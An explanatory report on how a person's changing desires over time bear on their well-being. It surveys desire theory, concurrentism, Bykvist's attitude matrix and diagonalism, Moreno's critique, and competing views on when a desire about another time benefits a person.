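# Changing preferences over time and which self's desires set a person's good

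## Desires, times and the problem of a changing person

People want different things at different ages, and often know in advance that they will. Anyone who thinks a person's good depends on what the person wants therefore has to decide whether to go by their present, past or future desires, or some mixture. Philosophers treat this question as part of the theory of well-being, the branch of ethics about what makes a life go well for the person living it. In practice, it comes up whenever someone plans for a distant retirement or makes a decision for a patient who can no longer make it.

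The usual example comes from *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. A person prefers an adventurous life to a quiet one when young, and the reverse when old. Suppose they have an adventurous youth and a quiet old age. How well does this life go, and which part is better? Youth is the better part according to the young person's preferences, but old age is better according to the old person's. One could reply that each of them is right at their own time. In *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, Bykvist (2022) sees a big drawback in this reply, because it leaves no stable answer to whether things got better or worse for this person over the years.

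Most people's desires change during their lives, so a theory of well-being that worked only for people with fixed desires would apply to very few. Bykvist lists causes such as choosing a career, becoming a parent, converting to a religion, falling ill and moving to a country with a different culture. Pettigrew observes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that people bring about some of these changes by their own decisions, while others, such as a shift in political views with age, come from forces beyond their control.

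### Desire theory

The problem is sharpest for desire theory, the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that what they want happens, whether or not they learn of it. (A preference is a desire for one thing over another, and this report uses "desire" and "preference" interchangeably where the comparison doesn't matter.) Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, ranks it among the leading theories of well-being, and it became especially well established among economists. Part of its appeal is that it is hard to believe we could benefit someone by giving them things they don't care about and never will.

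Nearly all desire theorists agree that the stronger a desire is, the more its satisfaction counts, but they disagree about whether a desire also counts for more because the person has had it for longer. They usually restrict the theory to things that people want for their own sake. In Heathwood's example, a woman wants snow in the mountains only because she is about to go skiing there. If she has to cancel the trip, the snow does her no good.

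A larger disagreement is about how to assess a whole life. One method is to add value for every satisfied desire and subtract value for every frustrated one. The other is to ask which life, taken as a whole, the person most wants to lead. The two methods can rank lives differently, since a person may prefer a life that contains less desire satisfaction in total.

The word "satisfaction" is slightly misleading because it suggests a feeling, whereas desire theorists normally mean only that the desired thing happens. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, adopts the philosopher Richard Brandt's definition, on which the fulfilment of a desire is "for the desired event to occur". If I want the rhinoceros to survive and poachers kill the last one this afternoon, my desire fails this afternoon, even if I never hear of it and my conscious life doesn't change. Similarly,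 a father may want his daughters to be happy whether or not he will ever know that they are, because he wants their happiness rather than the pleasant experience of believing in it.

Some theorists find this too permissive and require that the person be aware that the desire has come true. The drawback, as Heathwood notes, is that a spouse's affair then does a person no harm if they never find out and it affects nothing else in their experience. Many people think such an affair would still harm the person.

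Whether a past desire can still be satisfied depends on what satisfaction is. If satisfaction were a feeling that only a current desire could produce, nobody could satisfy a desire after losing it, and we could exclude past desires from an account of a person's good without further argument. If satisfaction is the occurrence of the desired event, a desire I had twenty years ago and have since lost can still be satisfied tomorrow. Whether that would do me any good is a separate and disputed question.

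Giving up desire theory does not by itself remove the difficulty. Bykvist points out that it arises for every theory on which well-being depends even partly on a person's attitudes, whether desires, emotions or judgements of value. This includes theories on which well-being also requires objectively worthwhile things, as long as the person's attitude to those things affects how well their life goes.

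### When a desire is held and what it is about

A desire has two dates, the time when the person has it and the time of the thing desired. The British philosopher R. M. Hare based a terminology on this distinction in *Moral Thinking* (1981), and most later writers have used it or something close to it.

A now-for-now desire is a desire held now about what happens now, such as wanting the rain to stop while waiting for a bus in it.

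A then-for-then desire is one that a person has at another time, past or future, about that same time. For example, the person at the bus stop has no interest in coffee now, but at seven tomorrow morning they will want to drink some then.

A now-for-then desire is a desire held now about what happens at another time. Rønnow-Rasmussen gives the example of someone who has a medical appointment tomorrow and today wants the doctor to tell the truth about their health. Such desires can also be about the past, as when a person wishes they had not spent all their money on the lottery yesterday.

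A desire about the future can become a past desire about the present simply because time passes. Heathwood imagines wanting for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday. This is a now-for-then desire. As the day approaches his interests change, and when it arrives he is strongly averse to jumping out of an aeroplane. This aversion is a now-for-now attitude, and it concerns the same jump he wanted to make at thirty-five.

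Heathwood thinks it plausible that a man who used to want to skydive at forty, but no longer does, should not jump, perhaps no matter how long or how strongly he wanted to. But that verdict may depend on the kind of desire he had. He probably wanted to skydive at forty only if he still felt like it then. Such a desire is conditional on its own persistence.

Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, uses a restaurant meal to show how this condition removes an apparent conflict between present and later desires. He is about to order a huge dinner and wants dessert afterwards, but by the end of the meal he will be full and will not want it. Bricker compares entire outcomes, including what he will want in each of them. Given that he will be full, his options are eating dessert without wanting it or skipping it without wanting it. If his present desire is conditional on its own persistence, he prefers to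 skip dessert even now, while he is hungry. The earlier desire therefore does not count in favour of dessert, and it does not conflict with the later one.

Bricker contrasts this with a harder case. A man has spent his life trying to write a masterpiece that will make him famous after his death. He finishes it, falls fatally ill, and in his last moments calmly decides that posthumous fame means nothing to him. He can still send the manuscript to a publisher or leave it where nobody will find it. Bricker thinks it extremely unlikely that the man's younger self wanted publication only on the condition that he would go on wanting it. If asked whether to leave the decision to his altered later self, the young man would have answered "definitely not!", so his earlier and later desires really do conflict.

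Personal ideals are similar to the manuscript example. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future, and this desire applies even to a future in which he has become dishonest and lazy and hates honesty and health.

We can tell the two kinds apart by describing the change of heart to the person beforehand and asking whether they would still want the thing to happen. Ordinary speech often leaves it unclear which kind of desire someone has. "I want to live by the sea when I'm seventy" could express either, and the speaker may never have considered which. Nagel's young adventurer could also have either kind. He disagrees with his older self if he thinks a quiet life is a waste at any age, but not if he means only that it would bore him now and is content to let his older self choose how to live.

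### Times, lives and choices

Temporal well-being is how well off a person is at a particular time or during a period, while lifetime well-being is how good the person's whole life is for them. The claim that lifetime well-being is the sum of temporal well-being needs an argument. Bykvist rejects it, partly because people have desires about the order of events as well as about the events themselves. For example, he would rather work hard and then receive some gratitude than receive the gratitude first, and no single moment contains that order.

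Both questions are about a person's good, not yet about what to do. Prudence is choosing what is best for oneself, so a theory of prudence needs an account of a person's good. For Bricker, the prudent act is whichever one would actually have the best results for the person, even if nobody could have expected the person to know that beforehand. He leaves open whether it is rational to be prudent. One can therefore accept that a quiet old age would be good for the adventurer and still doubt that he has to save for it at twenty. That doubt is about reasons for choosing and doesn't affect the account of his good.

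Desires can vary with the option a person takes as well as over time. Nagel's adventurer will come to like quiet whatever he does. Bricker describes a would-be philosopher whose only job offer is in rural Wyoming and who would otherwise drive a taxi in New York. He dislikes the thought of country living, and would go on disliking it as a taxi driver, but if he moved he would soon prefer rodeos to symphonies. His later desires depend partly on what he chooses now, so he cannot find out what they will be before choosing and use them to decide. Bykvist calls this change across possible worlds, as opposed to change across the times of one life, and the two can occur together.

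### The attitude matrix

To represent change within a single life, Bykvist introduced the attitude matrix, a table whose rows are the times at which a person holds attitudes and whose columns are the times those attitudes are about. Positive numbers stand for favouring something, negative numbers for disfavouring it, and zero for neutrality. Numbers further from zero stand for stronger attitudes. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, fills in the matrix for Nagel's case as follows.

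| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Young self | +10 | −5 |
| Old self | −3 | +7 |

Moreno and Bykvist both use "selves" to mean one person at different times. Neither takes a side on what makes someone the same person over time or supposes that a human being is literally made up of several smaller ones.

The top row contains the young person's attitudes. He loves his adventures (+10) and dislikes the quiet old age ahead of him (−5). The bottom row contains the old man's attitudes. He mildly disapproves of his wild youth (−3) and likes his present life (+7). The +10 and the +7 are attitudes to the person's life at the time he has them, while the −5 is an attitude to his future and the −3 to his past.

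The table depends on some simplifying assumptions. The two periods are equally long, and the strengths of attitudes at different times are comparable, so it makes sense to add a young man's 10 to an old man's −3. The attitudes are also unconditional. If the young man's dislike of a quiet old age were conditional on his still having it when old, the −5 would not belong in the table.

How well off is he, then, in each period? Moreno sets out three ways of getting an answer from the same four numbers.

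If we read by row, we count all the attitudes the person has during a period, whatever time they are about. The young man wants his adventures but not the quiet old age to come, so his youth scores 10 − 5 = 5. His old age scores −3 + 7 = 4.

Reading by column means adding up all the attitudes the person ever has towards a period. The young man's attitude towards youth is 10 and the old man's is −3, for a total of 7. Their attitudes towards old age are −5 and 7, for a total of 2.

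Reading by diagonal, we count only the person's attitude towards each period while living through it, which gives 10 for the youth and 7 for the old age. This reading fits the view of desire theorists who, like Hare, admit only now-for-now and then-for-then desires. Bykvist defends it as an account of temporal well-being, and Moreno argues against it.

| Reading | Youth | Old age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
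| By row | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| By column | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| By diagonal | 10 | 7 | 17 |

The row and column sums always agree, because both methods add up all four cells and differ only in how they group them. The diagonal sum is 8 higher, at 17, because it leaves out the −5 and the −3. Bykvist thinks that attitudes towards other times affect lifetime well-being, though not well-being at any particular time, and he does not fix how much weight they should have, so 17 is not his figure for the whole life.

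With Moreno's numbers, youth is the better period on every reading, by a margin of 1, 5 or 3. The readings agree only because of the particular numbers chosen. Bricker describes a man who achieves everything he set out to do when young and then, entering old age, looks back on it all with disgust. To represent someone like him, we can change the old self's −3 for youth to −10 and keep the other numbers the same. By row, youth still scores 5, while old age falls to −3. By column, youth drops to 0 and old age stays at 2, so old age becomes the better period. By diagonal, youth is still worth 10 and old age 7, because the old man's disgust is about his youth rather than the time at which he feels it.

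## The view that only desires held at the time count

One response to changing desires is to judge each part of a life by the desires the person has while living it, as in the diagonal reading of the attitude matrix.

### Hare's requirement of prudence

In *Moral Thinking* (p. 105), Hare turned the idea into a rule for choosing, which requires everyone always to have an overriding preference for satisfying their now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as fully as possible. Suppose the adventurer can sign a contract at twenty that will keep him on expeditions in his seventies and change nothing before then. At twenty he rates such an old age at +8, but he knows that at seventy he will rate it at −6 and a quiet life at +7. Under Hare's rule, he should ignore the +8 and refuse to sign.

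The rule rests on a conception of happiness. Sarch (2013), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Time*, quotes Hare's suggestion that the happiest man is the one who "most has, at all times, what he prefers to have at those times". Hare's moral theory also depends on a right way to weigh one person's preferences against each other. Rabinowicz (2009) explains in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* that Hare settles conflicts between people by turning them into conflicts within one person. A driver who wants to move someone's bicycle out of a parking space imagines being the cyclist, and so acquires an aversion, as strong as the cyclist's, to the bicycle being moved if he were in the cyclist's place. He then weighs the two preferences as he would if the car and the bicycle were both his.

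On Sarch's reading, Hare also thinks that what it is rational to do at a given moment depends only on the desires one has at that moment. This creates a problem, because a twenty-year-old may want the expeditions more than he wants to please himself at seventy. Hare avoids it by requiring him to have a further preference that outranks his preference for the expeditions. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, remarks that this requirement can easily look ad hoc.

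Hajdin also mentions that one could make the exclusion of now-for-then preferences easier to accept by arguing that genuine ones are extremely rare and that most remarks which seem to express them express something else. Many remarks about the distant future probably do express something else. But Bricker's young writer really does want posthumous publication whatever he may think later, and the rarity of such desires would be no reason to ignore his.

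A better defence of Hare's rule would show that the desires it leaves out don't affect how well the person's life goes. Several desire theorists have argued for this claim about well-being without relying on Hare's theory of rational choice.

### Wanting and getting at the same time

Concurrentism is the view that a person benefits only when the desire and the thing desired exist at the same time. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, builds this into the definition of satisfaction. If someone wants fame today and gets it tomorrow, when they no longer want it, their desire for fame was not satisfied. How long they wanted it beforehand makes no difference. The benefit depends on whether they still want fame when they get it, how strongly they want it, and how long they both want it and have it.

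The main argument for concurrentism comes from two cases in Heathwood's *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006). Heathwood uses them to reply to Brandt, who gave up desire theory because he thought no version of it could handle unstable desires. In the first case, a man has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life, but a week before the party his taste changes to easy listening. If all his desires counted, we would apparently do him good by playing music he no longer wants to hear. In the second, a man wants to play pushpin, a trivial children's game, but from tomorrow until he dies he will want poetry instead. If only his present desires counted, we should give him pushpin for life. Concurrentism avoids both mistakes. The first man gets easy listening, and the second gets poetry, which he will want every day from tomorrow.

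Heathwood doubts that we can avoid the problem by counting only the desires people would have if they were fully informed, because a fully informed person's tastes can still change.

Concurrentism also accounts for the common disappointment of getting something one has stopped wanting. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick compared some objects of desire to Dead Sea apples, which turn to ashes in the mouth. Heathwood's modern example is a gadget ordered after a late-night television advertisement. On this view, if the buyer no longer wants it when it arrives, it does him no good. If he is glad to have it and stays glad, he benefits, even though clever marketing made him want it.

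A more general argument starts from the resonance constraint, the requirement that nothing is good for a person unless it engages them in some way. Bradley (2016), in *Well-Being at a Time*, defends a strict version of it. For something to go well for a person at a time, it must engage them at that time and must also be happening then. Bradley supports the second condition with the example of a girl who wants to be an astronaut and becomes one as an adult. Nobody would say that she had a wonderful childhood because of what she did decades later. (Other desire theorists date the benefit to her childhood, to her adulthood or to both together.)

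Bradley reports that the philosopher Dale Dorsey challenges this view by asking why a desire and its object should have to be at the same time, when desire theorists don't require them to be in the same place. The astronaut case is probably the best answer. If I want my sister in Australia to win her match today, the distance doesn't make her victory any less good for me today, but when the girl in the astronaut case is seven, nothing she wants has happened yet.

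In *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, Forrester argues that people don't benefit from getting something after they have stopped wanting it. Desire theorists naturally suppose that the benefit at any moment is proportional to how strongly the person wants the thing at that moment. Having no desire is the same as having a desire of strength zero, so the benefit is also zero. This argument covers abandoned desires but not the astronaut's desire, which was strong throughout her childhood.

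Forrester relies on a different kind of case for desires like hers. For example, a woman living in a noisy city longs for quiet. At forty she moves to the country and at once begins to long for noise. Her life contains both things she desires, but never at the time she desires them, and it is hard to see when she could be benefiting.

The case works only if she wants something like "quiet", which is present at some times and absent at others. Suppose instead that in 2030 she wants quiet in 2050. Forrester points out that a dated statement is true at all times if it is true at any. If 2050 will be quiet, it is already true in 2030 that 2050 will be quiet, so the desire and its object coincide. Concurrentism would then admit every now-for-then desire that comes true. Heathwood left it unclear whether desires about other times could be concurrently satisfied. To exclude now-for-then desires,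 a concurrentist has to go by when the quiet occurs, not by when it is true that it will occur.

Forrester adds the condition that the person be aware at the time of both wanting the thing and having it. He describes an author under a repressive regime who has a friend smuggle his manuscript abroad for publication. In one version, the author stops caring before the book appears and is indifferent when he hears about it. In another, he goes on wanting publication, the book appears, and he never finds out. Forrester thinks the author doesn't benefit in either version. A concurrentist who doesn't add the awareness condition has to say that the author benefits in the second.

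Heathwood's later view also takes the person's state of mind into account, but it requires only belief. On that view, a man benefits throughout his life from believing that he will get what he currently wants for himself at fifty, which is first rock and roll and later easy listening. A false belief would benefit him just as much. Forrester objects that people could then improve their lives by deceiving themselves. He also argues against ignoring awareness altogether. Someone could have excellent but misleading evidence that none of their desires has come true, when in fact all of them have. Every day is miserable for this person, and it seems absurd to call them perfectly well off.

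However, the awareness condition brings back the problem of the undiscovered affair. Concurrentists also don't need the condition to deal with change, since their view gives the right result in the birthday case without it.

Sarch, by contrast, distinguishes strong from weak concurrentism. Strong concurrentism counts only desires about the time at which the person has them. Sarch rejects it because it implies that the disgust Bricker's regretful old man feels about his youth cannot make his life any worse. Sarch defends weak concurrentism, which also counts desires about the past and the future, and which he says is close to Bricker's own position. The weak version gives the intuitive result about regret, but it no longer counts only desires held at the time.

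### Diagonalism

Bykvist's version of the view, diagonalism, applies to whole periods of life. A period is good for a person if and only if they favour it while living through it, and better the more strongly they favour it. It is bad for them if and only if they disfavour it while living through it, and worse the more strongly they disfavour it. Bykvist presents this as a constraint that any theory of temporal well-being should meet.

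He gives three reasons for accepting it. It provides a stable standard, because which period was better doesn't depend on when we ask. It satisfies the resonance constraint, since it would be odd to call a period good for someone who was indifferent to it at the time. And it lets us compare periods that the person was never able to compare. A small child has no idea what adult life is like, and the adult may be too old to remember early childhood. Two cells of the matrix are then blank, but the view still implies that childhood was the better period if the child favoured it more strongly than the adult favours adulthood.

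Bykvist tests diagonalism on a series of invented matrices. He leaves them abstract, but one fits the following story. A man spends ten years in a monastery and dislikes it, though he dreads the thought of life outside even more. He then leaves and runs a shop for ten years. He likes this life but admires his monastic years more.

| | Monastery | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Self in the monastery | −2 | −4 |
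| Self in the shop | +4 | +2 |

Both selves prefer the monastery, but Bykvist concludes that the monastery years were worse for the man, because he disliked them while they lasted and liked the second period. This conclusion conflicts with the appealing principle that a period is better for a person if he prefers it during both of the periods compared.

If the shopkeeper remembered how unhappy he had been, he would stop admiring those years if he were someone who favours a past life only on condition that he favoured it then. Someone with an ideal of holiness might still admire them. The diagonal verdict is convincing as an account of how the shopkeeper was doing in each decade. It is much less convincing about which decade he should be more glad to have lived, because he has never changed his mind on that question.

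The principle behind the tempting conclusion has a worse problem when there are more than two periods.

| | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| First self | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second self | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Third self | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The first and second selves both prefer the first period to the second. The second and third selves both prefer the second period to the third. But the third and first selves both prefer the third period to the first. If shared preferences settled the matter, each period would be better than one of the others and worse than the other, so none would be best. Letting the remaining self vote in each comparison doesn't change this, because it would be outvoted two to one. If each period is instead scored only by the self living through it, all three score 2 and are equally good.

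Each row and each column of this matrix adds up to 6, so reading by row or by column also makes the three periods equal. We therefore need other cases to choose between these readings and the diagonal. Bykvist describes someone who strongly favours both periods of their life during the first (20 and 20) and equally strongly disfavours both during the second (−20 and −20). The first period seems much better, but reading by column gives both periods a total of 0.

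He aims two more matrices at the rival readings. In both, the person dislikes the first period at the time (−2) and likes the second at the time (+4), so life seems to have improved. The matrices differ only in the person's attitude, during each period, to the other one.

| Earlier self's attitudes | Later self's attitudes | By row | By column | By diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, 2 | −4, 4 | 0, then 0 | −6, then 6 | −2, then 4 |
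| −2, −4 | 2, 4 | −6, then 6 | 0, then 0 | −2, then 4 |

Reading by row implies no improvement in the first matrix, because the young person's hopes cancel out present misery and the older person's bad memories cancel out present contentment. Reading by column shows that improvement but implies none in the second matrix, where reading by row does show one. Only the diagonal shows the improvement in both. The exact zeros depend on assuming that a liking and a disliking of equal strength cancel out.

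Bykvist also argues that well-being at a time should depend only on what is the case at that time. He doesn't put much weight on this argument, because it seems to imply that knowing or remembering something about the past can't make a person's life better now.

### Plans that take years

Most of what people care about takes time, such as raising children, finishing their training or building a house. Desires for these things are seldom only about the moment when people have them. A theory that ignored all desires about other times would leave out much of what makes a life successful.

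Bykvist agrees, so he restricts diagonalism to temporal well-being. He imagines a person who finishes their great work and immediately falls into a coma, during which they have no attitudes. Someone else gets the manuscript published. Before the coma, the writer favoured the current period to degree 1 and the next period, when the book would be published, to degree 2. If we read by column, the writer is better off in the coma than while writing. Bykvist rejects this, but he also thinks it would be wrong to ignore the writer's desire. On his view, publication makes the life as a whole better without making the writer better off at any time.

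In his view, it does so by giving the life a better overall structure. This good either has no date or belongs jointly to the time of the desire and the time of its object. He treats the case of a depressed artist the same way. She couldn't appreciate her achievements at the time but comes to value them when she is older. Her change of heart improves her life as a whole but doesn't make the depression any less bad.

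This answers the objection but doesn't settle how good a whole life is. Bykvist suggests only that the weight of a desire about another time may depend on how long the person had it, how it arose, how psychologically connected the earlier and later selves are, and how valuable the desired thing is. Two people who accept diagonalism could therefore agree about how good each year of someone's life was and still disagree about how good the life was as a whole.

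### The watch and the ring

Moreno thinks that Bykvist conflates two questions. To separate them, she replaces periods with objects. Someone receives a watch and a ring when young and keeps both for life. The young self rates the watch at +10 and the ring at −5, and the old self rates them at −3 and +7. We can ask how well off this person is when young, given both possessions, and add the young self's two ratings to get 5. We can also ask how good the watch is for this person over a lifetime, and add the two selves' ratings of it to get 7. Both questions are sensible, but neither is answered by the diagonal, which combines the young self's rating of the watch with the old self's rating of the ring.

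The two questions are easy to confuse when a person's attitudes are about periods of life, because the person has desires during a period and also has desires about it. Moreno suggests using the row to answer "how well off are you during this period?" and the column to answer "how good is this period for you?" She doesn't insist on this wording, as long as we keep the questions separate.

To explain why the diagonal seems right, Moreno changes the story so that the young self loses the watch and only the old self receives a ring. The young self's −5 could then mean "I would hate having a ring", which is a counterfactual attitude, since the young self has none. Or it could mean that the young self actually objects to the old self's having one. If the attitude is merely counterfactual, the two selves don't disagree, and the diagonal contains everything that matters. If the objection is real,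 Moreno sees no reason to leave it out of an account of how well the young self's desires are satisfied. She thinks that we usually imagine the counterfactual attitude. A young man who loves grapes may seem to want grapes in old age, when he will dislike them, but he probably just likes the thought of eating them now.

Moreno uses this to answer Bykvist's two matrices. In the matrix whose rows sum to zero, the person is equally well off in both periods, but the column totals show that the second period is better for them. In the matrix whose columns sum to zero, the two periods are equally good for the person, but they are better off in the second. Moreno suspects that anyone who still feels the diagonal captures something more is treating real attitudes as counterfactual ones.

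The distinction would also matter in practice. On her view, someone who wants to be with a friend when the friend is worst off should look for the lowest row total, while someone deciding whether an extra period would make a life better should look at that period's column.

Moreno is right that there are two questions, and her second explains why the monastery case is less clear than Bykvist suggests. Her use of the row for the first question is harder to accept. She imagines the unhappy young person saying that the hope of a better future made life worth living. The young person feels that hope at the time, so a diagonalist can count it as part of what they favour about their youth. Testing the row reading requires a case without hope. Suppose an unhappy girl wants a fulfilling adulthood, wrongly expects never to have one, and gets it twenty years later. The row reading implies that this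 later adulthood made her childhood less bad, even though she didn't believe at the time that it would happen. Few people would accept that, and it would mislead a friend trying to work out when she most needed comfort.

Concurrentism has more trouble with desires about the past. In *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, Choo (2025) describes Helen, who loved karaoke at university and didn't care how well she sang. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and, looking at old photographs, wants to have sung well back then. She did sing well, though she doesn't know it. Choo thinks having sung well is good for her now, and that concurrentism wrongly denies this. A second case supports concurrentism. At twenty-one, Gary wants to live in Japan. During his twenties he loses all interest, and at thirty he has to move there for work. Choo thinks living there doesn't benefit him.

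The difference may be that the singing has already happened when Helen wants it, whereas Gary's trip to Japan has not yet happened when he wants it. A diagonalist can reply that the singing makes Helen's life as a whole better but doesn't make her better off at fifty. Forrester would deny that it improves even her life as a whole, because she never finds out. Anyone who shares Choo's intuition about Helen should conclude that the diagonal wrongly excludes some desires, but only desires about the past.

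### Fleeting and fluctuating desires

Even when people get something while they want it, the strength of their desire at that moment can be a poor guide to how much they gain. Mariqueo-Russell, in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, compares a driver's sudden, intense wish to shout at another motorist with a moderate wish, held for years, to finish writing a book. If the strength of a desire when it is fulfilled determines the gain, shouting is worth more than finishing the book. And if the writer's enthusiasm dips just before the last page, finishing is worth much less than it would have been moments earlier.

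A concurrentist could say that the driver's desire merely feels strong. This reply has some merit, because the strength of a desire isn't the same as the strength of the feeling. People can want very much to keep their jobs without feeling anything about it on an ordinary day, and someone can forget that they want to pay off a credit card and still want to. But Mariqueo-Russell points out that this only makes the awkward cases rarer, since some brief desires really are strong and long-standing ones really do fluctuate.

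A related problem is that desires can change in strength while they are being fulfilled, as the wish to be on a rollercoaster can. Heathwood proposes treating a desire as lasting only an instant or a very short interval, with one strength in each interval. Suppose the intervals last a second. A ninety-minute football match then contains 5,400 satisfied desires to be playing football, while reaching the summit of Everest may satisfy a desire for a single second. The wish to reach the summit would have to be thousands of times stronger to count for as much. If the world ended just after the climb, the climber could not make up the difference by enjoying the memory for years.

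Mariqueo-Russell proposes adjusting for stability. The value of fulfilling a desire depends on its average strength over the time the person has had it, and increases with the length of that time. If the wish to finish the book has strength 6, 5, 7 and 2 in four successive years, the drop in the last year lowers the average only from 6 to 5. Each additional year adds less value than the one before, because otherwise a faint wish held for decades could outweigh almost anything.

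Oddly, if a desire counts for more the longer one has had it, people can apparently gain by delaying its fulfilment. Mariqueo-Russell accepts this for an ambition such as climbing Everest before one dies, which may become more central to a person's life over the years. But a thirsty person gains nothing by waiting, because they want water now and every minute without it frustrates that desire.

Averaging also implies that a desire that has grown steadily stronger counts for no more than one that has faded, if both lasted equally long and had the same peak and low. Many people would rather fulfil the growing desire. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that this is because fulfilling it usually feels better, and the pleasure also satisfies the desire for pleasure.

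One can combine the stability adjustment with concurrentism by requiring that the desire still exist when its object does. But the value of fulfilling a long-held desire then drops suddenly when the desire disappears. Suppose someone has wanted something at strength 9 for thirty years and the desire fades only in the final week. If its strength is 1 on the day, its fulfilment counts for nearly as much as ever, because the average has hardly moved, but if its strength is 0, fulfilment counts for nothing. Simple concurrentism avoids this jump because the value falls to zero along with the desire. If the strength of a desire in earlier years affects what its fulfilment is worth today, it is hard to explain why those years should stop mattering once the desire is gone.

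## When a desire about another time benefits a person

If Choo is right that Helen, who at fifty wants to have sung well at university, benefits from having done so, we still need to say when she benefits, since the singing and the desire are about thirty years apart. Choo calls this the timing question. Concurrentists avoid it by denying that she benefits at all, but anyone who thinks a desire about another time can benefit a person has to answer it.

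On some other theories of well-being, it is easy to tell when a person benefits. If pleasure is what is good for people, a pleasure benefits them while they feel it. But a desire theorist who says only that Helen's life contains a benefit can't yet tell us whether she is better off at fifty than she was at twenty.

In the difficult cases, the person never has the desire and its object at the same time. At twenty-one, Gary wanted to live in Japan, but when his company sends him there at thirty, he is indifferent. If he had still wanted to live there, even a concurrentist would agree that he benefited.

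### Possible dates for the benefit

On the time-of-object view, a person benefits when the desired thing happens. This fits the ordinary thought that things go well for us when we get what we wanted. But some desires are fulfilled only after the person has died. If I want humans to visit Mars and they do in 2400, the view implies that things are going well for me in 2400. Bradley calls such results absurd and finds hardly anyone who holds the view. One exception is H. E. Baber, who thinks an author benefits at the moment a journal accepts their paper, even if the author is already dead.

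On the time-of-desire view, a person benefits while they have a desire, as long as what they desire happens at some time. Dorsey defends this view in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal* (2013). His main example is a desire he has in January 2010 to climb Everest in 2012. He develops an aversion to the idea in 2011 but has to make the climb anyway. If the climb benefits him, it does so in 2010, when he wanted it.

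Bruckner (2013) reaches the same view in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, starting from desires that take time to satisfy. Bradley describes two of his examples. Olivia wants all day to work all day, and she does. By mid-morning she is already getting what she wants, although this depends on her still being at work in the afternoon. Paul wants all day to submit a paper by six o'clock, and he does. Bruckner sees no reason why later events can't affect how well Paul's morning goes if they can affect Olivia's.

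Bradley answers that in the morning Olivia is already getting something she wants, whereas Paul is only going to get something he wants. We may need to see the rest of Olivia's day to know whether she is working all day, but she has already started working. Nothing Paul wants has begun, so her case gives us little reason to say his morning is going well.

Eden Lin has developed a view on which a person benefits at the time of the desire or the time of its object, whichever is later. Forcehimes (2019), in *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits*, introduces it with two examples. In the first, you gave a speech last night and thanked your host out of habit, without wanting to. This morning you can't remember whether you did, and you want to have done it. If you benefit, you seem to do so today. In the second, you want a journal to accept your paper tomorrow. It does, but by then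 depression has left you without the desire. If you benefit, you seem to do so tomorrow. Lin calls the view asymmetrism because the benefit sometimes falls at the time of the desire and sometimes at the time of its object. He doesn't endorse it, but argues that it is the best option for desire theorists who think people can benefit even when the desire and its object don't overlap in time.

Lin adds that the person must exist at the time of the benefit, which avoids the result about Mars. Bradley finds this requirement ad hoc. Suppose someone wants rhinos to exist, stops caring about them, and later dies. On Lin's view, the survival of rhinos still benefits this person after they stop caring, but not after they die. If it doesn't matter that they no longer have the desire, it is hard to see why it should matter that they no longer exist.

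Duncan Purves proposes that the benefit falls at a fusion of the two times. Gary would benefit at a time made up of the period when he wanted to live in Japan and the period when he lived there, but not within either period alone. A class that meets on Mondays and Fridays also occupies a time with two separate parts. Choo finds the proposal puzzling because part of the class takes place on each day, so we would expect part of the benefit to fall in each period.

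On Choo's own view, a desire about the past can benefit a person while they have it, but a desire about the future cannot benefit them if they have lost it by the time what they desired happens. Bradley had described this view in 2016 and ranked it just behind concurrentism.

| View | When Helen benefits from having sung well | When Gary benefits from living in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Time of desire | At fifty | At twenty-one |
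| Time of object | At university | At thirty |
| Later time | At fifty | At thirty |
| Fusion | At the two periods together, but at neither alone | At the two periods together, but at neither alone |
| Choo's view | At fifty | Never |
| Concurrentism | Never | Never |

Only Choo's view gives the results he defends in both cases. He believes the result about Gary holds even if Gary's desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it.

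Choo compares two possible lives to rule out the suspicion that singing well seems good for Helen only because it got her other things she wanted at the time. She sings well in both, with the same effects, but only in one does she later want to have sung well. He thinks she is better off in that one, but this is less obvious than he suggests. She has acquired a desire that, without her knowing it, is already satisfied, and it isn't clear that she gains anything from this. It is easier to believe that she would be worse off if she wanted to have sung well and had sung badly.

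Choo admits that not everyone shares his intuitions about both cases, so he also argues from two general principles.

### No benefit without the desire, and none before its object

Dorsey's principle is that a person benefits at a time only if they have the relevant desire at that time. It applies the resonance constraint to each moment of a life.

According to Lin's principle, a person benefits at a time only if every necessary condition for the benefit holds then or held earlier. For a desire theorist, those conditions are that the person desires something and that it happens. Choo gives the analogy of a lecturer who doesn't have tenure today because the application won't succeed until next month.

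The time-of-desire view satisfies Dorsey's principle but violates Lin's, because it implies that Gary benefits nine years before he moves. The later-time view implies that he benefits when he no longer cares, which violates Dorsey's principle but satisfies Lin's. The time-of-object view violates both, because it implies that Helen benefited at university, years before she had the desire.

Purves claims that fusion satisfies both principles. Choo replies that Gary's desire to live in Japan lasted for only part of the combined time. Someone who enjoyed only the first half of a football match did not enjoy the two halves taken together, and Choo thinks the same is true of desiring.

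Concurrentism and Choo's view satisfy both principles, which together explain why Choo treats the past and the future differently. Once Helen has sung well, it remains true for the rest of her life that she did, so the condition still holds when she later forms the desire. Gary, however, loses his desire by the time he moves, so he never has it while it is true that he has moved.

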